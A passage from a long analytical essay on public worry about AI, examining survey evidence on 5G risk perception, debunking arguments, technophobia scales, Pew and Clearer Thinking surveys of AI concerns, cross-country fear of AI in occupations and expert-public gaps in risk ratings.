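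Two people who give 5G a high rating might therefore have quite different reasons, and neither need be a worrier. Both doubt official assurances, and that doubt also affects their views of 4G and vaccines. By the strict definition, a worry this easy to predict from views of 4G isn't a distinct judgment about 5G, even though it is far from a general tendency to worry.

### Whether the facts moved anyone

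Shortly after the first survey, an expert group published a national report on mobile phones and radiation, and Frey used it for an experiment. He randomly divided some of his respondents into four groups. Three received extracts by post, as a summary, a press release or a list of key points, and the fourth received nothing. In early 2020 he surveyed 839 people again.

Most people who got a letter knew about the expert report, and most of the control group didn't, so the letters reached their readers. No version of the letter substantially changed average perceived risk. According to the University of Basel's *Risky or not?* (2021), Frey had deliberately kept the intervention subtle. A single letter is a weak test of whether facts matter, but it is a stronger test than most because people read it at home among their other post, as they would in real life.

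Individual opinions changed in both directions, so the changes cancelled out. The intraclass correlation, a measure of stability, was between 0.71 and 0.77 for perceived risk in the four groups. Any effect like Johnson and Tversky's could explain only part of the remaining quarter or so of the variance, which also includes response errors and real changes of mind.

People whose dread had grown tended to see more risk than before (a correlation of 0.19 between the changes), while those who had come to trust the authorities more, or had learned more about 5G, tended to see less (−0.12 and −0.11). Among the 341 people Frey could still question in December 2022, the correlations were 0.29, −0.27 and −0.16. These correlations can't show which change came first.

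Over the three years, average perceived risk in the new samples fell from 56.3 to about 50 (the 2023 report gives both 48.6 and 51.5), and by then 61% would have leaned towards voting for 5G. The three strongest predictors were still dread, trust and hypersensitivity. Growing familiarity may have calmed people, or the protests may have faded.

### From source to error

Proof that someone's worry about AI came from a sad film or from their politics would not show that AI is safe. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed by the fire and imagined a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of later evidence, regardless of how he thought of it.

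A debunking argument is more careful. Its premises are that a certain source produced the worry and that this source would have produced it whether or not the threat was real. Its conclusion is that the worry gives us no evidence of the threat. The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated the idea with a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you find out that someone slipped you this pill, you should stop trusting your belief until you have checked a history book, even though the belief is true.

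The argument is valid, but it removes only one reason for believing in a threat. If an illustrator has watched a frightening film about AI and also lost half her clients, she can stop counting the film as evidence, but the lost clients still give her a reason to worry. The argument also depends on both premises, and people who use it to dismiss public worry usually defend only the first.

The second premise holds for the mood in Johnson and Tversky's experiment, since a story about leukaemia would have raised estimates of homicide whatever the homicide rate was. The premise is much harder to defend for a person's feelings about the technology itself. Someone who feels uneasy about an AI system because it lied to them would probably feel differently if it hadn't.

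The argument also usually applies to only part of the public. Suppose some people would worry about AI whatever it was like. The rest respond imperfectly to what is happening, so 70% of them would worry if a threat were real and 20% would if it weren't. If everyone were in the second group, one person's worried answer would multiply the odds that the threat is real by 70/20, or 3.5. If 40% of the public would worry regardless, 82% of all people would worry if the threat were real and 52% if it weren't, so a worried answer would multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

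| Public | A worried answer multiplies the odds of a real threat by | A calm answer divides them by |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone responds to the evidence | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 40% would worry regardless | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 40% would stay calm regardless | 3.5 | 1.5 |

If some people would worry about AI whatever the facts, a worried answer is weaker evidence that the worry is justified. Calm answers are not weakened, because habitual worriers never give them. Likewise, people who would be calm whatever the facts weaken the evidence from calm answers but not from worried ones. A thousand worried answers also count for less than a thousand independent judgments, since people get their ideas about AI from the same news and from each other.

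The case of 5G suggests that the 20% figure may be too generous to the public. In 2019, 70% of Frey's respondents rated the health risk of 5G above the midpoint of the scale, although researchers haven't established that it harms health at permitted levels. If 60% of people would worry about any prominent new technology, and 70% would if it were really dangerous, a worried answer would raise the odds of danger by a factor of only about 1.2. So a high percentage in an AI poll is weak evidence of danger on its own. That is a reason to look directly at the evidence about AI, which would be worth doing even if nobody were worried.

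### Error or perception

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong feelings make people misjudge risk. In his 2002 account of "probability neglect", people who vividly imagine a terrible outcome focus on how bad it is and largely ignore how unlikely it is. They then demand expensive protection from remote dangers and overlook common ones. Sunstein wants governments to respect people's values but not their factual errors, and relies on experts and cost-benefit analysis to separate the two.

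One of the experiments he drew on has not held up well. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported in 2001 that people preferred cash to a kiss from a favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was small. This suggested that probability matters less when feelings are involved. FORRT's replication record, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists one attempt, part of a large 2018 project across many laboratories, which found a tiny difference (d = −0.08) in the opposite direction. Probability neglect rests on other evidence too, but this result is a reason to be less confident about how strong it is.

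Slovic agrees that feelings can mislead, and points out that advertisers exploit them. But he thinks they also carry information about what people care about, and in 2006 he, Kahan and two colleagues criticized Sunstein for treating disagreements about values as mistakes. Sunstein replied that people often fear the wrong things, and that fears based on factual errors aren't a good basis for law, even if they are described as cultural.

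The philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further than Slovic. She argues that emotions such as sympathy, indignation and fear are a way of judging moral features of a situation, including whether a risk is fair and whether the people exposed to it had any choice. An engineer who felt nothing about the people living below a dam would miss some of these features, even if her calculations were perfect. Roeser accepts that emotions, like eyesight, can be wrong and need checking, and that reasoning and other people's emotions can correct them.

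Much of this dispute disappears once it is clear which question people are answering. Sunstein's test is the right one for judging how likely AI is to cause a disaster, since a worry that would be just as strong at one in a million as at one in ten is a poor guide to likelihood. But if people are judging whether companies should be allowed to impose that chance on everybody, their worry may be a response to the lack of consent, which is the same at either probability. Answers to "how concerned are you?" can reflect either judgment. A pollster could separate them by asking how likely an outcome is, and then whether it would be acceptable for companies to take that chance.

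Worries about AI can also come from a person's worldview. An egalitarian may object to AI because a few companies own it, and a conservative because it unsettles established ways of life. These objections express values, and tracing them to a worldview doesn't show that they are mistaken. But if the same two people disagree about how often driverless cars crash, at least one of them is wrong about a fact, and their politics may well be the reason.

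### Debunking the calm

These arguments all apply to people who aren't worried, too. In Johnson and Tversky's experiment, a cheerful story lowered people's estimates of risk by about as much as a sad one raised them. The affect heuristic implies that people who enjoy using a chatbot will tend to think it is safe, whether or not it is. Kahan's hierarchists and individualists have as much of a stake in dismissing some dangers as egalitarians have in believing in them.

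In a 1994 American survey, James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that about 30% of the white men gave exceptionally low risk ratings to nearly every hazard, and that this group accounted for most of the gap between white men and everybody else. These men tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than the others, and to trust institutions more. They may have been better informed, or they may have had less to lose from most hazards and more to gain from the industries that produced them. We can't tell which from their ratings alone.

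Feelings can also fail to respond to a danger because it is too large. Slovic and others have found that people often give more to help one named child than to help many anonymous victims. Slovic calls this loss of feeling as the numbers grow "psychic numbing". A person who is "not concerned" that AI could threaten human survival may have thought about it and judged it improbable, or the thought of eight billion deaths may arouse no particular feeling in them. In the second case, their lack of concern is not evidence about the risk from AI.

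## Whether AI worry separates from worry about other new technologies

A calm person with no strong political views may still dislike most new technology. If AI polls mainly measure that dislike, people who worry about AI should also worry about driverless cars and gene editing, and asking about AI would add little to asking about technology in general.

### Skeptics, cautious people and optimists

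The management researcher Tingting He makes the most explicit case for a general unease about new technology. *It's not the AI, it's us* (He, 2025) reanalysed a Pew survey of 10,260 US adults from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Pew had asked how excited or concerned people would be if AI did six kinds of work, and how they would feel about new techniques that could change human abilities in six ways. The study averaged each person's answers to each set to get one score for AI and one for human enhancement.

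She then used k-means clustering, which sorts people into a set number of groups so that each person is in the group whose average is closest to their own scores. Three groups fitted well, and adding more made little difference. She called the group most concerned on both scores the skeptics (2,951 people), the least concerned group the optimists (2,639), and the third group the cautious (4,336). She didn't weight the answers to match the population, so these numbers aren't estimates of how many Americans belong to each group.

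Pew had also asked half the sample about driverless cars, facial recognition and social media algorithms, and the other half about gene editing, brain chips and robotic exoskeletons. The skeptics were the most negative about all six technologies and the optimists the least. The groups ranked in the same order on general questions about AI, technology and science. He concludes that people's dispositions "shape their responses more strongly than contextual variation". He advises companies that want their staff to adopt AI to focus less on changing products and more on building trust.

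The unchanging order is her main evidence, but her method almost guaranteed it. Dividing a scale of concern into three creates a low, a middle and a high group. If enough people answer, those groups will fall in the same order on any other question that correlates with the scale, even weakly. If a researcher sorted adults into short, medium and tall, the tall group would probably also have the highest average shoe size, weight and income, but that wouldn't show that height explains most of the differences in income.

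The order shows that people's opinions of these technologies are related, but not how closely. If they were unrelated, the skeptics would have had a one-in-three chance of being the most negative group on each question.

### How much the groups explain

He tested the differences between the groups with F values. An F value compares the differences between group averages with the differences among people inside the groups, and it grows with the size of the sample. With three groups, it converts into the share of variance that the groups account for:

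share = 2F / (2F + df)

Here df is the number of people who answered, minus three. For driverless cars, F was 592.4 and df was 4,977, so the share is 1,184.8 / 6,161.8, or 19%.

| Question | F | Variance explained by the groups | Chance that a random skeptic is more negative than a random optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned or excited about AI | 2,046 | 29% | 89% |
| Driverless cars | 592.4 | 19% | 82% |
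| Exoskeletons | 498.8 | 17% | 80% |
| Brain chips | 452.8 | 16% | 79% |
| Gene editing | 374 | 13% | 77% |
| Technology in general | 318.4 | 11% | 75% |
| Science in general | 209.3 | 8% | 71% |
| Social media algorithms | 152.9 | 6% | 68% |
| Facial recognition | 40.83 | 2% | 60% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes answers follow a bell curve and the groups are evenly spaced. For facial recognition, guessing that a skeptic is more negative than an optimist would be right only slightly more often than a coin toss. The difference is still highly statistically significant because about 5,000 people answered. In a sample that large, groups that explained just 0.12% of the variance would pass the usual 5% significance test.

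These shares somewhat understate the influence of general concern. If concern follows a bell curve, dividing it into three groups keeps about 81% of its variance, so the original scores would probably have explained about 24% of the variance in opinions of driverless cars. The six technology questions also allowed only positive, negative or unsure answers, which measure opinion crudely. But even if better measurement doubled every figure in the table, general concern would still explain less than half of the variation in opinions of any of the six technologies.

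The shares also vary widely between technologies, which is hard to reconcile with He's conclusion. Driverless cars and facial recognition both rely on AI, yet the groups explain about twelve times as much of the variance for driverless cars as for facial recognition. Pew asked about police use of facial recognition, so opinions of the police may have mattered more than opinions of technology. The social media question was about software that looks for false information, and people may have answered it according to their politics.

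Showing that disposition outweighs context requires comparing differences between people with differences between technologies. The F values can't show this, because each one concerns a single question. In the first section's invented table, Carla rates every hazard higher than anyone else does, yet differences between the hazards account for 57% of the variation in the nine ratings and differences between the people for 43%. Each of Pew's respondents rated three technologies, so the survey data would allow this comparison.

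The advice to companies doesn't follow either, because fixing a bad product could improve everybody's opinion of it without changing the order of the groups.

### Older measures of unease about technology

In the 1980s, as computers spread through offices and schools, psychologists wrote questionnaires to measure computer anxiety, meaning nervousness about using a computer. Technophobia is the broader fear or avoidance of new technology. McClure's measure of technophobia included fear of robots and AI, so it can't show whether fear of AI is separate from fear of other new technologies.

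The Technology Readiness Index, which the marketing researcher A. Parasuraman introduced in 2000, measures how inclined people are to adopt new technology. *The Factors Influencing Older Adults’ Decisions Surrounding Adoption of Technology* describes its four parts. Optimism is the belief that technology gives people more control, flexibility and efficiency. Innovativeness is the sense of being a technology pioneer. Discomfort is a tendency to feel overwhelmed by technology, and insecurity is a general skepticism or fear of it.

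Blut and Wang (2019), in *Technology readiness*, pooled 193 samples with 69,263 people and found that the four parts of technology readiness form two dimensions. One attracts people to technology (optimism and innovativeness), and the other puts them off (discomfort and insecurity). A person can therefore be both keen and uneasy, so measuring only one dimension gives an incomplete picture of their attitude to technology.

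An early test of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale gives some idea of how well the index predicts opinions of AI. The researchers gave both questionnaires to 99 people and scored the answers so that higher numbers meant a more favourable view. A positive correlation therefore means that people more at ease with technology tended to be more at ease with AI.

| Part of the index | Correlation with positive attitudes to AI | Correlation with (lack of) negative attitudes to AI |
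|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Innovativeness | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Insecurity (reversed) | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Discomfort (reversed) | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The measures in the second column are more closely related to AI worry. Optimism and insecurity each share 18% to 19% of their variance with negative attitudes to AI. Correcting for the imprecision of the questionnaires, as with the French anxiety scores, raises this to about 29%. With a sample of 99, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.43 is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.58. Still, technology orientation seems to predict opinions of AI considerably better than trait anxiety does.

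When the researchers used optimism, innovativeness, discomfort and insecurity together to predict negative attitudes, only optimism and insecurity were significant predictors. Those two are mostly about what technology does to people in general, while innovativeness and discomfort are about how someone gets on with devices. This fits the expectation that early adopters can still think AI will be bad for society, and that people who struggle with devices may have no objection to it.

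The link seems to have persisted after chatbots arrived. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2026) shortened the scale to ten statements and tested it on a representative sample of 500 people in the UK in 2024. Scores on the short version were again related to those on the readiness index. Positive and negative attitudes to AI remained two separate dimensions, as they are for technology in general.

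Neither result shows that general unease about technology is a matter of temperament. *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles* treats technology readiness as a fairly stable, attitude-like part of personality, but people can also acquire it from experience. For example, a parent may have concluded from the history of social media that companies release products first and deal with the harm later. She would score high on insecurity and would probably worry about AI too. Her worry would be based on evidence, though not on evidence about AI.

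A strong correlation between worry about AI and worry about technology in general could also mean that AI has changed people's view of technology. Somebody who answers a question about "technology" in 2026 may well be thinking of AI.

The measured link between AI worry and general technology worry also depends on the questions asked. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a German survey experiment, measured the risks people see in technology using statements about everyday life, such as that technology causes stress, distracts people and makes face-to-face contact worse. Someone who fears autonomous weapons may not mind phone notifications, so a weak correlation between such a scale and AI worry would be partly due to the scale's focus on everyday harms.

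### Passing a test of discriminant validity

Psychologists who develop a new questionnaire usually check its discriminant validity, meaning whether it measures something different from existing ones. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) checked whether AI anxiety was distinct from technophobia by surveying 1,151 adults recruited through mailing lists, social media, schools and community settings. A typical AI anxiety item was "I feel uneasy about the increasing role of AI in daily life", and a typical technophobia item was "I avoid new technologies whenever possible."

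The answers fell into nine factors, including separate ones for AI anxiety and technophobia. Both factors also passed two standard tests, but these tests are easier to pass than they sound.

The first test uses the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which is the average correlation between questions from two different scales divided by the typical correlation between questions from the same scale. If the two scales measure the same thing, the ratio is close to 1. Researchers commonly accept a ratio below 0.85 as evidence that the scales are distinct. Since the ratio estimates what the correlation between the scales would be without random error, two scales could share 72% of their stable variance and still pass.

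The second test, the Fornell-Larcker criterion, requires two scales to share less variance with each other than each shares, on average, with its own questions. That average was 54% for technophobia and 58% for AI anxiety, so the two scales could correlate at up to about 0.73 and still pass.

Uğur and Dursun report correlations of about 0.15 to 0.61 between their factors, so AI anxiety and technophobia shared at most 37% of their variance. That figure is more informative than whether they passed the tests, which they did.

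In Uğur and Dursun's study, people who used AI were more anxious about it than people who didn't, averaging 3.82 and 3.60 on a five-point scale, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in technophobia. If AI anxiety were just technophobia, both should have differed between the groups in the same way. This is decent evidence that AI anxiety and technophobia are separate. However, Uğur and Dursun reworded items from older questionnaires to be about AI, which could blur the distinction they were testing. Some of their results also conflict, since AI anxiety rises with willingness to learn about AI in the simple correlations (0.61) but falls with it in their regression.

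Opinions of a particular AI system may have even less to do with general attitudes to technology. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested two measures of how far people think an AI system is aligned with their values. Among 225 people, these correlated at only 0.17 and 0.11 with affinity for technology, and the second correlation could plausibly be zero. They were more closely related to finding the system creepy, with ratios of 0.43 to 0.58. Neither measures worry, but the results suggest that affinity for technology is a poor guide to whether someone will trust a chatbot's values.

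Worry about AI can also be compared with worry about a danger that has little to do with new technology. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, used a 2024 Pew survey that asked Americans about speeding, drunk driving, distracted drivers and other hazards on local roads. Enthusiasm for AI was almost independent of these concerns. People who saw more danger on the roads were slightly less enthusiastic, but the correlation was only −0.07, which is about 0.5% of the variance.

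People who were more concerned about human drivers tended to be less enthusiastic about AI in general, but they gave AI slightly better marks for driving once Rafe and Das allowed for that enthusiasm. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Rafe and Das explain the lower enthusiasm with the affect heuristic, as a feeling of danger that spreads from the roads to AI, though general risk sensitivity would also explain it. The better marks for driving look more like a judgment, since dangerous human drivers are a reason to prefer an alternative.

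### Whether AI is a different kind of technology

Some psychologists think AI should provoke worries that other technologies don't, because it can take over roles that only people used to fill. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), contrast it with nuclear power, genetically modified food and 5G. People might well ask whether a robot that cares for their parents is sincere enough for the job, but they don't ask this about those technologies.

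Dong and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about six occupations: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. Respondents rated how much each job requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, and to what extent AI could ever have them. They then rated their fear of AI in each job from 0 to 100. The researchers counted how many of a job's requirements each person thought AI could meet, and expected people to be less afraid when they thought it could meet more.

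The prediction was right, but the effect was tiny for individuals. Each requirement that people thought AI could meet went with about one point less fear, so someone who thought AI could meet all eight would be about eight points less afraid than someone who thought it could meet none. The number of requirements people thought AI could meet explained 0.4% of the variance in fear.

When Dong and colleagues used averages for each occupation in each country, the match between traits and jobs explained 40% of the variation, much as averaging had strengthened relationships in the early psychometric studies. This match therefore helps to explain why people fear AI judges more than AI journalists, but not why one person fears AI judges more than their neighbour does. Even with averages, the expected pattern didn't appear in China, Japan or Turkey, and people feared AI judges much more than the model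 predicted.

Some of the traits may also matter more than others. In the same early test of the attitude scale, the 99 people rated how comfortable they would be with AI in 42 uses. Eighty were uncomfortable with AI as a family doctor, and 80 with AI as a psychological counsellor. But 89 were comfortable with AI translating speech and 85 with AI working in car factories, which are also jobs people have long done. People seem to mind AI more when the job calls for judgment or sympathy, and evidently aren't uneasy just because it takes over human work.

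Dong and colleagues didn't ask about other technology, so their findings don't show that fear of AI differs from fear of other technology. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure mistrust of science, which could influence both fears. A researcher could test their argument by asking the same people about technologies that differ in two ways.

| | Takes over a human role | Doesn't take over a human role |
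|---|---|---|
| **Uses AI** | AI judge, AI care worker | AI that forecasts storms or searches for planets |
| **Doesn't use AI** | Self-checkout machine, automatic ticket barrier | Gene-edited crops, 5G masts |

If general technology anxiety explains AI worry, people's worries in all four boxes should correlate about equally. If people worry about the loss of human roles, worry about AI judges should correlate more with worry about self-checkout machines than with worry about AI storm forecasts, and the mismatch between traits and jobs should predict worry in the left-hand column but not the right. If people have a view of AI as such, worries in the two top-row boxes should correlate with each other, even though AI storm forecasts don't replace anyone they are likely to meet.

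## Whether people tell AI threats apart

Surveys that list many AI threats find that the public as a whole worries much more about some than about others. Worry about AI could be largely separate from unease about other technology without varying in this way, because someone who simply disliked AI would be about as bothered by AI-written junk on the internet as by autonomous weapons. People who worry about one AI threat do also tend to worry about the rest, so their answers partly reflect a more general worry too.

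### Sixteen worries about AI

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey of 403 Americans that Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for reasoning and decisions, ran through its own recruitment platform in October 2025. Participants saw 16 possible harms from AI, one at a time in random order, and rated their concern about each from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

People were most concerned about misinformation, including deepfakes, followed by scams and manipulation, and the use of AI for authoritarian control. Of the other items, only job losses, in fourth place, had a confidence interval that overlapped with any of these three. The next eleven had similar averages, and included concentration of power (5th), superintelligence (13th) and relationships with AI companions (15th). The possibility that AI systems might suffer came last by a wide margin, and was the only item with an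 average below 2 ("somewhat concerned").

Travis M. suggests that people think AI suffering is improbable or wouldn't matter morally. Either would be a belief about that one threat. But AI suffering is also the only item on the list in which AI is the victim, so people who simply dislike AI might care about it least. The gap at the top of the list is better evidence that people distinguish between threats.

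Other surveys find broadly the same worries at the top of the list. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that cybersecurity is the biggest concern worldwide, followed by manipulation, loss of privacy and job losses, with bias and inaccuracy lower down. In Verasight's poll, 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in what AI produces, compared with 82% for job losses and 81% for bias. These figures are close together because "at least somewhat concerned" is such a weak standard that most people meet it for every threat.

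How threats rank also depends on which ones researchers include. Clearer Thinking left out data centers' pollution and water use, issues that became more prominent while the survey was running. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) criticizes much of the research for asking about harms to society while assuming that AI tools work. Clearer Thinking's 16 items included no plain malfunctions, such as a hospital system giving the wrong dose.

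### A clear ranking and a strong common factor

Concern about each of the 16 threats correlated positively with concern about every other (0.48 on average), and a single factor accounted for about half the variance. Travis M. concludes that it makes sense to talk about a person's overall level of concern about AI. The median person averaged 2.63 across the 16 items, and three-quarters of people averaged more than 2.

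This doesn't conflict with the ranking, because people can agree on the order of the threats and still differ in how high they rate all of them, like Ana and Carla in the first section.

However, the correlations show that Clearer Thinking's participants didn't all rank the threats in the same order. By the arithmetic used for the Finnish survey, an average correlation of 0.48 among 16 questions implies a first component that explains 51% of the variance, close to what Travis M. found, and a very reliable total score (0.94). But the general factor accounts for only 48% of the variance in any one answer. If the answers follow a bell curve, about a third of the people who worry more than average about deepfakes worry less than average about job losses. Some of them will have misread a question or clicked carelessly, but the rest seem to view the two threats differently.

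Participants were also more worried about society than about themselves. High concern about AI's effects on society was more common (55%) than high concern about its effects on their own lives (35%). Some 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

### Who worries about which threat

Twelve characteristics, including age, education, income, politics and religion, together explained 8% of the variance in people's overall concern. This is a slight overestimate, because twelve irrelevant characteristics would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of 403. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a significant difference that was large enough to matter.

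Self-rated knowledge of AI had almost no correlation with worry (a rank correlation of −0.06). Travis M. also found no sign of a curved relationship, such as beginners and experts both worrying more than people in between. The survey provides little evidence about the extremes, because only one participant claimed to know nothing about AI and only ten claimed to be experts.

Political views were unrelated to overall concern, but more conservative participants were less concerned about AI increasing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). The bias result could be due to chance, since the survey allowed nearly 200 pairings of a threat with a characteristic. The inequality result is much too strong for that, and a general tendency to worry can't explain it either, because such a tendency would affect all 16 answers.

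However, people may rate AI threats differently for reasons that have little to do with AI. Travis M. notes that conservatives may simply be bringing their existing views on inequality to a question that happens to mention AI. The same may be true of other items. Someone may be very concerned about AI scams because their mother lost her savings to a phone scam that didn't involve AI. A researcher could test this by also asking about ordinary scams. If concern about AI scams correlated more with concern about ordinary scams than with concern about AI and jobs, the worry would be mainly about scams. So people can tell AI threats apart using their beliefs about fraud, war or unemployment, even if they have no beliefs about AI.

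Clearer Thinking also tested whether more detail makes people more worried. It gave 200 participants a one-sentence definition of each threat, and gave the other 203 the same definition plus a longer description with examples, such as drones in Ukraine for autonomous weapons. The second group's average concern was 0.14 points higher, which was not statistically significant.

Travis M. concludes that extra information made no difference, and suggests that people may already have had stable views, been too concerned to become more so, or been answering from their values. The evidence for no difference is fairly weak. If people's overall scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, typical for this kind of scale, the true effect could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.32. The short definitions were also far from neutral. The one for misinformation already mentioned "undermining public trust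 and democratic processes". The experiment therefore compared people who had read a short alarming text with people who had read a longer one.

### What the common factor could be

Clearer Thinking's survey asked about no hazard other than AI, which is its main limitation for understanding AI worry. The common factor in its answers could be an attitude to AI, general sensitivity to risk, or a habit of choosing high numbers.

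A question about an unrelated hazard, such as house fires, would have helped show how much of the 0.48 is specific to AI threats. If a general tendency to give worried answers, whatever its source, affects questions about fires and AI equally, the correlation between answers to the two would equal the share of variance that comes from this tendency. Subtracting that correlation from the 0.48 would leave the share common to AI threats alone.

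| Correlation between an AI threat and an unrelated hazard | Share from a general tendency | Share from an attitude to AI | Share specific to one threat, or random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40% | 8% | 52% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 28% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 43% | 52% |

The top row would fit the dispositional reading, and the bottom row would mean that people have a strong overall opinion of AI. Clearer Thinking's results fit both equally well. The Finnish survey gives some support to the top row because its 14 very different risks correlated at about 0.40, though that figure is probably an overestimate.

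The 2024 Pew survey that covered both AI and local roads is more helpful. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied latent class analysis to the answers of 5,255 people to look for distinct types of worrier. This method assumes that the population consists of several hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and finds the groups that best reproduce the data. They used six questions about particular AI concerns (bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses) and three about AI in general, and settled on four groups.

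| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six AI concerns | Speeding as a local problem (1 = major, 3 = none) | AI or human drivers (higher = humans better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29% | Extremely concerned | 1.38 | 2.42 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | Very concerned | 1.39 | 2.47 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | Somewhat concerned | 1.55 | 2.64 |
| AI Ambivalent | 11% | Mixed, often little or no concern | 1.59 | 2.32 |

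Rafe and colleagues conclude that people form qualitatively different groups, but their results look much more like a single continuum from low to high concern. In each of the three largest groups, the typical answer is the same for all six threats, and the groups differ mainly in how strong that answer is. The fit also kept improving as they added groups, up to the seven they tried, and 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still related within the four groups they chose. One would expect both results from dividing a continuous scale into four groups.

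People within the groups distinguished somewhat between threats. Among the extremely alarmed, the probability of being extremely concerned was 94% for impersonation and for misuse of personal information, but 74% for job losses. So at least about a fifth of this group did not simply tick the last box all six times.

More alarmed groups also saw worse problems on the roads, as the table shows for speeding. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for cultural theory, but they didn't measure worldview, and general risk sensitivity would produce the same pattern. The differences are also small. Judging by the reported standard errors, group membership explains roughly 2% of the variance in ratings of speeding, and AI concern correlates with ratings of the various road hazards at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. That would put Americans between the middle and bottom rows of the earlier table, with attitudes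 to AI contributing more than a general tendency to worry. The evidence isn't conclusive, partly because the road questions had only three answer options, which weakens correlations. The AI questions also used a different format, so a habit of ticking "extremely concerned" would raise the correlations among AI threats without affecting the road ratings.

The last column is harder to explain as general worry. The extremely alarmed rated AI drivers more favorably, relative to human drivers, than the Moderate Skeptics did. Rafe and colleagues attribute the pattern to trust in AI, but by their own figures the extremely alarmed were the most distrustful group, with 79% distrusting AI to make important decisions. A simpler explanation, as in the earlier analysis of the same survey, is that they think badly of human drivers. If so, they were comparing AI drivers with human ones, which someone with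 a general dislike of AI would not do.

### What AI is allowed to do

People also distinguish between uses of AI, and did so before most of them had used a chatbot. Earlier surveys had often asked about robots and AI together, or about "artificial intelligence" without saying what it would do. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, introduced a questionnaire that asks separately about four functions of AI: recognizing something, predicting how it will develop, recommending an action, and deciding on one. In autumn 2019 they randomly assigned 891 German volunteers to rate AI in lending, hiring or medicine. Respondents rated three similar statements for each function from 1 (not threatening) to 5 (very threatening). The averages are as follows.

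| What the AI does | Lending | Hiring | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Predicts | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Recommends | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Decides | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

People found AI that recognizes diseases hardly threatening, but AI that decides on their treatment very threatening. A general dislike of AI would have raised both ratings. The four functions also passed the Fornell-Larcker test of discriminant validity, but, as with AI anxiety and technophobia, measures that pass can still overlap heavily. Kieslich and colleagues' reliability figures imply that statements about different functions correlate on average at about 0.4 for medicine and 0.5 for lending and hiring, similar to the 0.48 among Clearer Thinking's 16 threats.

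In a pilot, 304 respondents couldn't tell perceiving and identifying apart, so Kieslich and colleagues merged the two functions. The final sample was unusually well educated (82% had the highest German school certificate), so the general public may draw fewer distinctions.

Dong and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people in 20 countries about their fear of AI in six occupations, and found that very different countries shared some distinctions. People feared AI judges most or second most in all 20 countries, and AI journalists least or second least in 17. The overall level of fear varied, with averages above 64 out of 100 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. To check that these differences between countries were more than chance, they drew 20 imaginary countries of 500 people each at random from the whole sample. The variance in average fear of AI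 in a given job was between 1.0 and 4.2 across the imaginary countries, and between 13.2 and 37.1 across the real ones.

Some of the variation between countries may come from differences in how people use a scale from 0 to 100. Those differences would affect all six ratings, so they can't explain why judges rank at or near the top in every country.

The match between what a job requires and what people think AI could offer explained 40% of the variation in these averages, but the job's requirements alone explained 29%. Much of the distinction people draw is therefore about how much they expect of a judge or a journalist, much like the case of conservatives and inequality. People can have firm and sensible views about courts and apply them to AI without knowing much about AI.

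### Seventy-one possible futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, used a much longer list of 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years. They compared the ratings of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI researchers. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it would be if it came true. The table shows some of the average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100.

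| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: researchers | Risk: public | Risk: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| determines warfare | 24 | 40 | 66 | 72 |
| administers justice | −29 | −6 | 65 | 40 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 13 | 67 | 38 | 62 |
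| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 79 | 21 | 5 |
| is humorous | −18 | 44 | −23 | −60 |

The public doesn't regard all of these as equally dangerous, and it agrees with the researchers on much of the ranking. The two groups' average ratings of how good or bad each development would be correlated at 0.86, and their average ratings of likelihood at 0.73.

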